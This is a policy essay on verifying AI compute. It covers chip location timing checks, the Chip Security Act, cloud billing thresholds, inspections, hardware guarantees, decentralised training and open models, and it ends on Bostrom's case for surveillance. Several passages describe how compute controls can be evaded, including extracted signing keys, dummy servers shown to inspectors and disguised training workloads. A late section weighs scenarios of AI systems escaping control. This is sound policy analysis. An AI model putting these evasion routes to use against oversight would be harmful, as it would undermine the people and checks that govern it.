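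Closer monitoring would begin only when a facility, or a group of linked facilities, passed a compute threshold. The compute calculation should specify a number format and include gaming and workstation cards. A company with a warehouse full of RTX 4090 Ds then couldn't avoid monitoring on the grounds that they are sold as gaming cards, and someone with one at home would have nothing to report. The registry would help the regulator find large clusters of data-centre chips that their owners hadn't declared.

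With these two tests, the line around gaming PCs is clear enough to write into law. It is less clear for workstations, because a maker can sell the same chip under two names, and some powerful professional cards would stay off the registry. The tests would also do little about large collections of gaming cards spread across many small sites. Both numerical limits would need revision as chips improve.

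## Can data-centre chips be monitored without reading what they compute?

Data-centre chips can be monitored for most purposes without reading what they compute. A regulator can find out where AI chips are, who owns them and who rents large numbers of them without seeing anyone's code or data. Checking what a developer did with the chips is harder, and the hardware that might do it without exposing trade secrets is still at the design stage.

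A narrow scheme would begin at the factory, where the manufacturer would register each chip and give it a secret digital key for later checks. Ansari notes that in 2023 fewer than two dozen plants could make chips finer than 14 nanometres, so few plants would need to register chips. Every later step would serve to catch false or missing entries in the registry.

### Locating a chip

*Chip Wall* (Shao, 2026) sorts the methods of locating a chip into three families. Roughly, the chip reports its own position (asset-reported), an observer works it out from the surrounding network (topology-based), or an observer times a signal to the chip and back (delay-based). IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* judged timing the most promising because an owner can fake a GPS position or route traffic through another country, but can't make a signal travel faster than light.

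A timing check has three steps:

1. A "landmark" server, whose position is known, sends the chip a random number.
2. The chip signs the number with its secret key and returns it, which proves which chip replied.
3. The server measures the round trip.

The furthest the chip can be from the server is:

maximum distance = signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond. If a signal takes 10 milliseconds to go from a server to a chip and back, it covers at most 2,000 km, so the chip is within 1,000 km of the server. A cautious regulator would use the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300 km per millisecond, because a smuggler could replace part of the cable with a radio link. That raises the limit to 1,500 km.

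Timing a chip's replies locates it well enough for many export cases. The coast of Hainan, in southern China, is nearly 2,000 km from Singapore, so a chip that replies to a Singapore server within 10 milliseconds can't be in China. Timing works less well near borders. Hanoi is only about 140 km from China, a distance a signal can travel both ways through a straight fibre in 1.4 milliseconds, and ordinary network delays can easily be longer than that.

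Delays can only make a chip look further away, so a slow reply doesn't prove that anyone has moved it. The regulator would have to try another server or ask the owner. A smuggler who leaves a relay computer in Singapore gains nothing, because the relay still has to wait for the distant chip to sign the number. He could cheat only by extracting the chip's signing key and putting it in a device near the server.

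The regulator learns the chip's identity, the time of the check and a maximum distance, but nothing about the chip's work. According to Ansari, the IAPS researchers estimated that setting up and running several dozen landmark servers would cost less than $1 million over several years. Ansari rates the software version as near-term, meaning it needs engineering but no fundamental research. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports compulsory location checks, says working prototypes exist on H100s. Google already tracks the AI chips in its data centres for security, according to two people quoted in Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling*.

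### What Nvidia's software collects

Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence is the most prominent tool in commercial use, but it collects much more than a location check needs. Customers install an open-source program on their servers, and it sends readings to a cloud service that Nvidia runs. Jacobs, in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, lists processor use, memory bandwidth, power, heat and the performance of connections between chips among the readings. Researchers use much the same signals to recognise AI training. The software can't change how a chip behaves or switch it off.

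The software can cryptographically verify that chips from Nvidia's two newest generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin, are genuine, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). Nvidia hasn't explained how government auditors will check the location data, or when the new requirement for some foreign cloud companies will take effect.

Customers seem to have some control over what Nvidia sees. In early November 2026, Tom's Hardware reported in *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* that the company did not automatically receive location data from every customer using the software. A government that wanted only location could require much less data, just each chip's signed reply and how long the reply took.

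### The Chip Security Act

The United States is close to requiring checks of this kind on exported chips. Eight members of the House of Representatives introduced the Chip Security Act on 15 May 2025, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025), and Senator Tom Cotton sponsored a Senate version. The bill's main proposal would give the Commerce Department six months to write rules requiring advanced chips to have a way to verify their location before they can be exported.

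*The Chip Security Act*, a Foundation for American Innovation paper that supports the bill, stresses that the bill prescribes no particular method. An exporter would have to notify the department if a chip was tampered with or turned up somewhere other than the place named in its licence application.

The bill puts off the more intrusive measures. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, explains that slowing chips down or collecting operating data would have to wait for a feasibility study and a review of the first stage. The department would also have to make sure the required mechanisms didn't create security holes. The Action Fund cites a clause against requiring kill switches or geofencing, which disables a chip outside a permitted area.

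The bill as introduced directs the department in general terms to give priority to confidentiality, but it does not limit who may see the records or how long officials may keep them. CSIS points out that the bill doesn't settle what happens if someone fakes the signals.

The original bill covers some consumer hardware, including the RTX 4090 gaming card. It defines its scope by four export-control numbers, which PC Gamer's *US senator announces a bill requiring geotracking in high end GPUs* lists as 3A090, 3A001.z, 4A090 and 4A003.z. The bill applies only to exports, so it wouldn't affect a card sold in Ohio, but a gamer in Germany could own a covered product. Congress could exclude consumer cards by limiting the bill to chips designed or marketed for data centres.

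The Straits Times' *Nvidia spy allegations likely to spur laws to tighten China's access* reports that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill in March 2026, unanimously according to its co-sponsor Bill Foster. The version that congressional leaders cleared for the annual defence bill on 3 December would require "a location tracking or inventory monitoring mechanism", according to Eastland. Inventory monitoring seems the weaker requirement, since a company might meet it by counting its chips regularly.

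### Is tracking feasible?

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, objected that tracking was untested. Other trade groups wanted the technology "validated at a global deployment scale" first. The Action Fund calls this circular, because companies are unlikely to deploy it globally until a law requires them to. The department could address most of this disagreement by starting with a few thousand chips in each of several countries and hiring a team to try to fool the system.

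Foster told MIT Technology Review, in an interview published on 12 November 2026, that Nvidia's representatives had privately responded, "yeah, of course we can do this". His account makes it hard to believe that the technology is infeasible. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) adds that Foster didn't ask why the company wasn't adopting such tools voluntarily.

His account is less new than it sounds, because the Action Fund quotes Nvidia as having already said that location software was "technically feasible to develop". But developing the software is easier than making it withstand smugglers on millions of chips, so the industry can reasonably call the system untested. The bill's supporters concede in a March 2026 letter, published by the Office of Senator Tom Cotton, that "no tool is foolproof".

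Some opponents worry more about sales. Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), an opinion piece by a former congressman, compares the bill with a 1998 law he voted for that put communications satellites under the same export rules as missiles. Foreign firms responded by building satellites without American parts. He fears that customers will now turn to Huawei, which shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, up from just over 300,000 a year earlier. The comparison is a fair warning about burdensome rules, but sending a signed reply to a timing check is a much smaller burden than getting a munitions licence. The check probably wouldn't be a customer's main reason to change suppliers, though distrust of American access to the chips might be.

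The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University, concluded in September that the signal from the chip may also be the cheapest way to comply, according to Infobae's summary of the MIT Technology Review article. Sworn declarations reveal even less than timing checks but are much easier to fake.

Foster's original plan went beyond checking the location of AI chips and would also have stopped them from starting up without a proper licence. Reuters noted that this would be technically more complex, and he left it for a separate bill he plans for 2027. A licence check can reveal as little as a location check, since it needs only the chip's identity and the date. But whoever issues the licences could shut down a company's chips by refusing to renew them.

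### Finding large customers from their bills

Cloud providers already record most of what a regulator would need to find large customers. Ansari lists the types of chip a customer rents, the chip-hours used (one chip-hour is one chip rented for an hour), how the chips are networked, and their power and bandwidth.

A provider can turn chip-hours into an upper limit on the size of a training run:

maximum FLOP = chip-hours × 3,600 seconds × peak FLOP/s

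An H100 running at its 16-bit peak performs about 3.6 × 10^18 FLOP in an hour. A run of 10^26 FLOP, the old American reporting threshold, would need at least 28 million H100-hours, or about 94 million at a more realistic 30% of peak speed. A provider could set its first warning at 2.8 million H100-hours, a tenth of the minimum. A laboratory that rented eight H100s for a year would use only 70,000. If developers trained with 8-bit numbers, which the H100 processes twice as fast, the provider would have to halve the limits.

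Chip-hours can't show whether a customer did one large run or thousands of small jobs. Networking records help, because a frontier run needs many chips on the same fast network for weeks. They won't settle every case, since a company serving a popular chatbot may rent similar clusters. The provider could then ask the customer what the chips were for, without having to open any files.

The Commerce Department's proposal of January 2024 was less selective. It would have required American cloud providers to verify the identity of their foreign customers and report those who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks. The identity check applied however little compute a customer rented, so it would have covered a foreigner renting one small server for a website. Executive Order 14110, which called for the reports on AI training, ended in January 2025, and the department doesn't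 appear to have finalised the rule.

Part of the idea returned through export controls in November 2026. New rules require overseas data centres serving customers in certain countries to identify the end users (The Korea Times, *The Nvidia scandal brings scrutiny of Chinese access to American chip technology*, 2026). An operator may need a licence even for chips it already has if it starts using them to supply significant computing power to a company headquartered in China (Kasanmascheff, *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*, 2026). To comply, the operator has to know who its customer is, where that company is based and how much compute it uses. The House has also passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let the department require licences for renting the chips remotely.

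Providers already use billing records every day, and the law now requires identity checks on some large customers. Pooling records across competing providers is still a proposal, but it could work with only customer identifiers and chip-hour totals.

### Checking the building

Inspectors can confirm that chips are at their registered locations without looking at the software. Ansari rates physical inspection as deployable now, and Nvidia already requires buyers of its high-end servers to accept visits, with mixed results. GZERO Media's *How China gets the AI chips it's not supposed to have* reports that Nvidia and the server maker Super Micro often leave the checks to local salespeople, who have an interest in making more sales. In one American case, smugglers allegedly showed inspectors dummy servers and used a hairdryer to remove labels and serial numbers.

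Better inspections needn't be more intrusive. An inspector could choose chips at random and have each one sign a fresh random number, which a dummy server couldn't do. If a fraction p of the chips is missing and the inspector tests n of them, the chance of finding at least one missing chip is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

If 5% of the chips are missing, an inspector who tests 60 at random has a 95% chance of noticing. If 1% are missing, the same chance requires testing 300. These numbers barely depend on the size of the data centre, as long as it has many more chips than the sample. The inspector learns serial numbers and the layout of the building, but doesn't need access to any customer's work.

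Inspections designed to catch a government that is actively cheating are further off. The highest level of a proposed auditing framework, as Ansari describes it, would combine short-notice visits, destructive tests of sample chips and continuous monitoring. The framework's designers say this level is not yet technically or organisationally feasible.

### Recognising training from outside

Workload classification needs more information, though not necessarily from inside the chips. The crudest source is the building's electricity meter. Training BLOOM, an open language model released in 2022, drew an average of about 150 kilowatts. A cluster of 100,000 H100s would draw about 70 megawatts at full load before cooling, more than 450 times as much. Hourly meter readings could reveal a frontier-sized cluster running continuously, but a run like BLOOM's would not stand out from the other work in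 a large data centre.

Ansari found no published false-alarm rate for detecting training from power use alone, and the software described earlier also needs other signals. Another sign of AI work is the share of a chip's instructions that are multiply-and-add steps, but measuring it requires reading the chip's internal counters. A regulator could start with the power meter and request finer readings only from large sites whose operators can't explain their power use.

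Even detailed readings may become less informative, because developers now train models partly by having them generate answers and rewarding the good ones. A training cluster can therefore spend much of its time doing the same work as a chatbot service. Ansari warns more generally that training and serving may become harder to separate. He rates classification software as deployable now for cooperative customers, but in the near term for those who disguise their work.

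### Hardware that reports only yes or no

None of these methods can show that a developer kept a detailed promise, such as not using a banned dataset or staying below an exact number of FLOP. A flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, is a design for showing this without giving the regulator any code or data.

The guarantee processor, the sealed second processor described earlier, would see the AI chip's instructions and data. It would check them against an agreed rule and produce a signed statement of whether the developer had followed it. Breaking the seal would erase the processor's secret keys and might permanently disable the chip. The designers recommend open-source components so that outsiders can inspect the checking logic.

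The idea of monitoring chips without reading what they compute is modelled on nuclear arms control. An inspector may need to confirm that a sealed container holds a warhead, but detailed radiation measurements would reveal much of the warhead's design, which the owner can't let a foreigner see. An information barrier is a locked instrument that takes the measurements, compares them with agreed limits and shows only a green or a red light. The United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency worked on such instruments from 1996 to 2002. Britain and Norway later jointly built a prototype that checked, among other things, whether plutonium had the composition used in weapons.

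Both sides of a nuclear inspection have to trust the measuring instrument. The owner worries that it will leak secrets, and the inspector worries that the owner has rigged it to report compliance. They can address both worries by building several identical instruments and letting the inspector choose some at random to take apart, while the others do the measuring. The same approach could work for guarantee processors, but on a much larger scale. A nuclear instrument makes one kind of measurement on a limited number of objects, whereas a guarantee processor would have to follow complicated software on thousands of chips at once, and its own code would need checking again whenever the rules changed.

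Ansari says flexHEGs still need research and development and have no working prototypes. Their designers are confident that some version is feasible but expect strong physical security to take several years. Some of the parts already exist in the H100, which can verify its own firmware, prove its identity and run confidential work in a protected area. Ansari considers these features suitable for checks on a single chip, but not yet for proving what happened in a frontier run across thousands of chips.

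Yonadav Shavit has proposed a different approach that uses ordinary chips with special firmware. During training, the firmware would occasionally save a copy of the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and give the verifier a short digital fingerprint of each copy. Inspectors would later collect the records from a sample of chips. The developer would then give the full history of the training run to a neutral computer that both sides trusted, which would check it against the fingerprints and send the regulator only the result. Shavit says that secure and efficient ways of checking the history still need work.

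### Is the conflict with privacy permanent?

Ansari argues that the conflict between strong verification and privacy is "structural, not incidental" and that better engineering alone can't remove it. But verification methods differ a good deal in how much they must disclose, and those in use today mostly disclose little about the computation itself.

| Method | Deployed | Prototype or trial | Proposal |
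|---|---|---|---|
| Location verification | Fleet Intelligence; Google's internal tracking | Timing checks on H100s | A legal duty for all exported AI chips |
| Cloud customer checks | Billing records; end-user checks under export rules | None known | Shared totals across providers |
| On-site audits | Visits to Nvidia's customers | None known | Treaty inspections designed to catch a cheating government |
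| Workload classification | Electricity metering | Classifiers tested on cooperative users | Classifiers that withstand disguise |
| Proof that a rule was kept | Identity and firmware checks on single chips | Nuclear information barriers, as a model | FlexHEG; Shavit's training records |

Ansari's claim is too strong when applied to the content of a computation. A zero-knowledge proof is a mathematical way to convince someone that a statement is true while revealing nothing else. Shavit considers such proofs too slow for large training runs, but better engineering could solve that problem. An information barrier achieves a similar result but requires both sides to trust a device.

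But even a yes-or-no answer reveals something. Suppose a competitor inside the monitoring agency knows only that a model took between 10^24 and 10^27 FLOP. If the agency can ask whether the total exceeds a threshold, and choose a new threshold after each answer, ten answers are enough to find the total to within about 1%. A privacy rule therefore has to limit the questions as well as the answers, for example by fixing one threshold in advance. Setting those limits is a job for lawyers and diplomats more than engineers, so Ansari is partly right.

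He also counts objections to control as part of the same conflict. Countries that import American chips won't want Washington to be able to disable them, and no privacy technology will change that. But a device can report a violation without having an off-switch, so a treaty could include only the reporting.

Engineers can't remove the conflict between privacy and monitoring when a regulator looks for hidden machines. Even a perfect proof about a declared cluster doesn't show that its owner has no other cluster. To look for one, the regulator needs data on undeclared sites, such as electricity use, chip deliveries and satellite images of heat from buildings. A more thorough search will collect data on more companies that have done nothing wrong, even if nobody reads their code.

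## What would monitoring only data-centre chips miss?

Monitoring only data-centre chips would miss training on large collections of gaming cards, training spread over the internet, training that now needs too little computing power to be noticed, and the use of finished models on home computers. Almost all of this work would reproduce capabilities that bigger developers already had, which is reassuring for some dangers but not for others.

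### Gaming cards in bulk

A buyer who can't get data-centre chips might collect gaming cards instead. IAPS simulated Chinese attempts to do this up to 2035 in three scenarios:

- Baseline: buyers import cards legally, but in small enough numbers not to provoke stricter export controls. IAPS considers this likely if controls on Chinese chipmaking work and the rules on gaming cards stay much the same.
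- Massive investment: buyers spend heavily and the market stays open to them. IAPS calls this implausible, because the United States would respond, and uses it as an upper bound.
- Improved enforcement: buyers have less access to the legal market and must smuggle some of their cards.

A well-funded effort could collect hundreds of thousands or even millions of gaming cards in ten years, though better enforcement might cut that to about a third. High-end gaming cards cost less than a tenth as much as data-centre GPUs and offer three to six times the theoretical performance per dollar, but they are slower at training large models. If they are a third as fast, as IAPS estimated for 2025, a million gaming cards would do the work of about 330,000 data-centre GPUs.

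IAPS concluded that such a stockpile could be used to reproduce GPT-4 quickly and, within five years, to train a model with as much compute as IAPS expected GPT-5 to need. But the stockpile would provide at most about a fifth of the compute that IAPS expected from AI chips made in China.

Several of these assumptions are now out of date. IAPS treated gaming cards as a substitute for data-centre chips that China couldn't legally buy. But in December 2025 the Commerce Department was reportedly about to allow exports of Nvidia's H200, according to an editor's note in IFP's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025). Since January 2026 it has considered applications to export chips of that class. Smugglers have also brought data-centre chips into China. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that these totalled 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025 (90% interval: 290,000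 to 1.6 million), about a third of the country's compute.

A stockpile of gaming cards now looks less powerful relative to frontier clusters, and less necessary, than it did when IAPS ran its simulations. IAPS compared its stockpile with training runs on tens of thousands of data-centre GPUs, whereas the largest site at the end of 2025 held about 470,000 H100-equivalents. IAPS also expected Chinese interest in gaming cards to depend mainly on the supply of Chinese AI chips, and Huawei's shipments have nearly doubled in a year.

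A million RTX 4090s would be hard to hide if someone used them for a single large training run. They would draw about 450 megawatts before cooling, 50% more than xAI's Colossus needed in March 2025. A facility threshold that counted every processor, not only data-centre chips, would cover the building that housed them.

A list of gamers in Europe or America would not help find a stockpile in China. IAPS instead recommends that the Bureau of Industry and Security track the flow of high-end cards, refuse licence exceptions to blacklisted companies, and make exporters check their customers.

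### Training spread over many sites

*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes large companies that combine their own data centres for one training run from communities that pool computers over the internet with no central control. People often discuss these two developments together.

Large companies already train models across multiple sites. Google DeepMind trained its first Gemini model across several data centres, according to Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* argues that companies could train frontier models at smaller sites near power plants with a few hundred megawatts to spare. *Pooling Europe's compute* (Andersson Lipcsey and Negele, 2026) presents the same method as a way for Europe to make up for its lack of large sites. Monitoring only data-centre chips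 would still catch this kind of training, provided that the compute threshold counts linked sites together, because a site that draws hundreds of megawatts is conspicuous and a registry would list its chips.

Training over the public internet is a more serious gap. The main technical obstacle is bandwidth, because computers training a model together must keep exchanging updates. A typical home connection uploads about 60 megabits per second. With the simplest method, training a model as large as DeepSeek V3 over such connections would take 5,000 years, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025). Developers have reduced the problem by letting each computer work alone for longer and compressing what it sends, but this makes training less efficient. A rough extrapolation by Epoch AI suggests that a run across 10,000 sites would need about six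 times as much compute as a centralised one to reach the same performance.

These methods work well enough to train real models. In 2024 the American company Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, which has 10 billion parameters (another name for weights), on a trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). The usual approximation for training compute is:

FLOP = 6 × parameters × tokens

For INTELLECT-1 this gives 6 × 10^22 FLOP. By the end of 2025, the largest models trained over the internet had used up to ten times as much, about a thousandth of what xAI used for Grok 4, one of the largest models of that year. Covenant AI was then training a 72-billion-parameter model. The company says training finished in early 2026 after about 1.1 trillion tokens, which works out to 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, in the same range as the earlier runs.

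| Training run | FLOP |
|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 6 × 10^22 |
| Largest internet-trained models by the end of 2025 | up to 6 × 10^23 |
| GPT-4 | 2 × 10^25 |
| Largest frontier models of 2025 | about 6 × 10^26 |
| 100 days on a network as large as Folding@home at its peak | 2 × 10^25 |
| A run on infrastructure worth as much as Bitcoin's | 3 × 10^27 |

The last two rows are hypothetical. Folding@home, in which volunteers lend their computers to simulate proteins, was at its peak the largest project of its kind. Bitcoin's network has about $30 billion of equipment, but its owners make money from it. Epoch uses both to judge how far training over the internet might grow, and thinks networks could become 30 to 3,000 times as large as today's.

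The compute used in internet-based training runs has grown about twentyfold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier training. If both trends continued, internet training would catch up in about five and a half years. Epoch doubts this will happen this decade, because nobody has shown that a volunteer or commercial network can gather enough hardware. The Bitcoin comparison shows that money could solve the hardware problem, but an investor with $30 billion could instead build a data centre and train more efficiently.

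Scattered computers are better suited to the stage of training in which developers reward a model's good answers, because generating answers requires much less communication between machines. In 2025 Prime Intellect used more than 800 computers this way to produce INTELLECT-2, starting from a 32-billion-parameter model that another developer had trained and released. If this stage takes up a growing share of training, more of the work will suit computers connected over the internet.

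Howard was therefore right that a rule covering only data centres would miss some training, but the runs it would have missed so far are about a thousandth the size of the largest. Some training over the internet also uses data-centre chips rather than gaming cards. INTELLECT-1 ran on H100s, which a registry of data-centre chips would list, although the registry wouldn't show that they were working together. A regulator could learn that from the organisers, since a project that depends on thousands of strangers has to advertise.

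### The same capability for less compute

A fixed threshold misses more each year because developers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less compute. Estimates of this efficiency gain range from about threefold to sixtyfold a year, largely because researchers measure different things.

The lowest figure comes from Ho and colleagues, who studied how much training compute language models needed to predict text equally well. Kembery cites their result that efficiency doubles every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 13 months. That is a 2.7-fold improvement a year, usually rounded to three. Epoch AI researchers later put many benchmarks on a single scale and estimated that the training compute needed for a given score falls about sixfold a year. Aaron Scher of MIRI compared models released between 2023 and 2025 and estimated a 16-fold to 60-fold fall a year, including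 improvements made after the main training run. He presented this as a quick analysis that might contain major mistakes.

At a steady rate, the time until a capability needs a hundredth of the compute is:

years = log(100) ÷ log(yearly improvement)

| Yearly improvement | What it measures | Time to a hundredfold fall |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | Training compute for equally good text prediction | 4.2 years |
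| 6-fold | Training compute for the same score on combined benchmarks | 2.6 years |
| 16-fold | Training compute for the same benchmark score, with later improvements (low estimate) | 1.7 years |
| 60-fold | The same (high estimate) | 1.1 years |

Once the computing power needed to train a model as capable as GPT-4 has fallen a hundredfold, 200 H100s could do it in about 39 days, instead of 20,000. A cluster of 200 is the size a small company might have, far below a threshold aimed at frontier developers. Counting from GPT-4's release in March 2023, the hundredfold fall would be complete by mid-2027 at the slowest rate and would have been complete by spring 2024 at the fastest.

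Microsoft's Phi-4, released in December 2024, shows how much estimates of progress in training efficiency depend on the test. Training it took about 9 × 10^23 FLOP, roughly a 23rd of GPT-4's total. In data collected by Epoch AI, users rated its answers slightly below those of GPT-4's June 2023 version, which implies that training efficiency improved about sixfold a year. But Phi-4 scored 57.5% on a set of difficult science questions, compared with 31% for GPT-4, so the improvement was faster on that test. Microsoft also trained Phi-4 partly on text written by larger models. This kind of copying probably accounts for much of the improvement in the highest estimates, so they are a better measure of how fast others can catch up than of how little compute a developer would have needed to reach the capability first.

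The cost of a given AI capability has been falling for years. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, give the example of an image classifier that cost over $1,000 to train in 2017 and $5 in 2021, a fall of almost fourfold a year due to both cheaper hardware and better algorithms. Running models has become cheaper too. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of a given level of benchmark performance drops five- to tenfold a year, but this is what customers pay to use models and has no direct bearing on a training threshold.

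Efficiency gains also make internet training more capable than its size suggests. If internet-based runs keep growing twentyfold a year and the compute needed for Grok 4's abilities falls threefold a year, the thousandfold gap would shrink sixtyfold a year. An internet-trained model could then match Grok 4 by late 2027, or by early 2028 if slow connections meant it needed six times as much compute. It is far from certain that both trends will continue. But internet training could reach today's capabilities well before it reached the frontier, and fixed compute thresholds would gradually become less useful as a measure of what a model can do.

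A regulator could lower the threshold as efficiency improved. If efficiency improved threefold a year, a threshold of 10^26 FLOP would have to fall to about 4 × 10^23 within five years to keep covering the same capability. It would then cover many universities and small companies. The alternative is to let the threshold rise with the frontier and accept that older capabilities will spread.

### Models on home computers

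People don't need to train a model if they can download one. Several leading developers, especially in China, publish the weights of their models, and anyone with enough computer memory can then run or modify them.

Epoch AI measured how long models that fit on one gaming card lag behind the best models. Nvidia's RTX 5090, with 32 gigabytes of memory, can hold a compressed model of about 40 billion parameters. Up to August 2025, the lag averaged 7.4 months on a set of science questions, 7.3 months on a broader knowledge test, 6.3 months on a combined index and 12.4 months in users' ratings. In July 2025, for example, a 32-billion-parameter model from LG scored 74% on the science questions, nearly matching the 75% that OpenAI's o1 had reached in December 2024.

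These figures probably understate the lag in practical use, since developers of small models often tune them to well-known benchmarks. *How far behind are open models*, a LessWrong post covering open models of any size, finds them four to six months behind on public benchmarks but eight to ten months behind on private ones. The private figure seems more trustworthy because developers can't see those benchmarks in advance. Epoch AI estimates that open models of all sizes have lagged by an average of four months since January 2026, but the best of them need several data-centre chips to run at full quality.

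Monitoring only data-centre chips would miss someone using a model on a gaming PC. It can still detect the training of a leading open model, because that requires a large cluster. A regulator who knew about the training could require safety tests before the developer published the weights. Pilz and colleagues recommend giving outside researchers controlled access to advanced models instead of publishing them, because publication is irreversible. Limits on publication would work only if governments cooperated, since an American rule doesn't bind a developer in China. Once the weights are public, even a registry of every graphics card wouldn't show who was using them; regulators would have to monitor workloads on home computers.

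### Why new capabilities still appear first in large clusters

Pilz and colleagues offer the main defence of narrow monitoring. Their model has two steps. A developer's money buys a number of operations, and those operations produce a certain level of performance:

performance = f_a(f_h(investment))

Here f_h is how much computing a dollar buys, and f_a is how well algorithms turn computing into performance. As both improve over time, a given level of performance becomes cheaper, so more people can reach it (the access effect). A given investment also buys better performance, so the biggest spenders advance too (the performance effect).

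As efficiency improves, a dangerous capability that no developer can yet reach becomes available first to the developer with the largest budget, then to one with a medium budget, and eventually to an individual. By then the biggest spender has gone much further, and its lead grows even faster because large developers also increase their spending. If Grok 4's abilities did become available to an internet-based project in late 2027, frontier developers whose compute grew fivefold a year would by then have about 15 times Grok 4's compute for their largest runs. Combined with the threefold yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency, this would make those runs equivalent to about 100 times Grok 4's compute.

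The model also gives a rough estimate of how much time narrow monitoring provides. If algorithms improve threefold a year and hardware gets 1.4 times cheaper each year, the cost of the capability falls about 4.2-fold a year. Someone who can spend a thousandth as much as the leader could then afford it after nearly five years. If algorithms improve sixtyfold a year instead, that takes about a year and a half.

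Downloadable models shorten the delay that narrow monitoring provides to less than a year for many capabilities. The delay therefore depends less on efficiency than on whether developers publish their models or fail to prevent their theft. Secrecy can lengthen it, because frontier companies now publish few of their best methods and smaller developers may therefore not benefit fully from improvements in algorithms.

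The leaders' advantage can also shrink if a task has a performance ceiling. Computers have recognised handwritten digits with more than 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so more compute no longer helps much. Followers can also do well with less compute. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs*, DeepSeek nearly matched OpenAI on some tests with a fraction of OpenAI's training compute. But DeepSeek still needed about two thousand data-centre chips, so its success is stronger evidence that followers can catch up than that gamers will overtake the leaders.

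### Which dangers this is enough for

Monitoring only data-centre chips is most useful when the danger depends on how an attacker's AI compares with a defender's (relative capability), and much less useful when it depends on what the attacker can do however good everyone else's AI is (absolute capability).

Cyberattacks mostly belong to the first group. A company with the strongest model can look for software flaws and fix them before weaker models learn to exploit them. AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute, found that GLM-5.2, the open model most capable of cyberattacks among those it had tested, performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Earlier open models had lagged by six to ten months. CAISI, AISI's American counterpart, judged GLM-5.2 "still significantly less capable" than the strongest closed American models. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* gives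 a lag of six to seven months for GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2.

A large software company can fix serious flaws in half a year, but many hospitals and small businesses would still be running the old versions. There is little sign of widespread harm so far. Polls by Epoch and Ipsos in June and September 2026 detected no increase in the share of American adults who had experienced a cyber incident, though three months is a short time and attacks on companies may not show up in such polls.

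Monitoring only data-centre chips also works well for harms that require AI on a very large scale, because compute limits how many copies of a model someone can run as well as how good the model is. A gaming PC might run a few copies of a small model, while a company with 200,000 data-centre chips can run enough copies of a frontier model to do the work of a very large organisation.

Biological weapons are a harder case, because a better model may not protect anyone from a pathogen that a weaker one helped to design. Specialised models may also need very little compute. Pilz and colleagues estimate that training AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, took about 10^20 FLOP, which a single H100 could perform in about four days. AlphaFold is a valuable scientific tool, cited here only to show that compute is a poor guide to what a biological model can do.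 Sastry and colleagues list specialised low-compute models among the limits of governing AI through compute. For such models, controls on laboratory equipment and on orders for synthetic DNA are likely to achieve more than monitoring chips. Monitoring only data-centre chips would still give some warning of dangerous abilities in general-purpose models.

Monitoring only data-centre chips offers almost no protection against the frauds and fake images that models on home computers can already produce. Howard's preferred approach, punishing harmful uses, makes more sense for these harms.

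If only the most capable AI systems are at risk of escaping control, a government that watches the largest clusters knows where the danger will first appear and can intervene. If any system above a fixed level of performance would escape control, the government can stop the first developers but must then deal with a growing number of others. Pilz and colleagues warn that a coordinated pause would probably work only while few developers had the capability, and that a long pause would require strict oversight of compute around the world.

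Narrow monitoring could still be enough if researchers used the extra time to learn how to control such systems, or if defences improved before the systems spread. If neither happened, narrow monitoring would only postpone the danger, so some people conclude that monitoring must eventually cover ordinary computers.

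## Could the danger justify monitoring everyone's hardware?

The danger from AI could justify monitoring everyone's hardware only if people could cause a catastrophe with ordinary computers, no defence was good enough, and the monitoring caught nearly everyone who tried. There is no good evidence that ordinary computers are enough to cause a catastrophe today, and catching nearly everyone who tried may be impossible. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has made the strongest case for extreme surveillance, but he was writing about dangerous technology in general, not chips.

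### Bostrom's argument

Bostrom (2019), in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. He asks what would have happened if anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with some glass, a piece of metal and a battery. Governments couldn't have controlled such common materials. A real bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which governments can control because they are so hard to produce.

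His hypothesis is that if technology keeps advancing, some set of capabilities will eventually make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless governments become far better at stopping individuals and at cooperating with each other. He defines devastation as harm at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's people, or the loss of more than half of world output for over a decade. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it's false.

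Bostrom arrives at surveillance by ruling out the alternatives. If mass destruction became easy, some people would attempt it even if it killed them. He thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to this "apocalyptic residual", which would be more than 8,000 people today. Secrecy would fail because other scientists would rediscover the method. Restricting the materials would fail if everybody already had them, and punishment doesn't deter people who are ready to die. He guesses that even halving the number of such people would reduce the risk by only 5% or 10%, since a handful might be enough to cause the destruction. The remaining option is to watch everyone closely enough to intervene while an attacker is still preparing.

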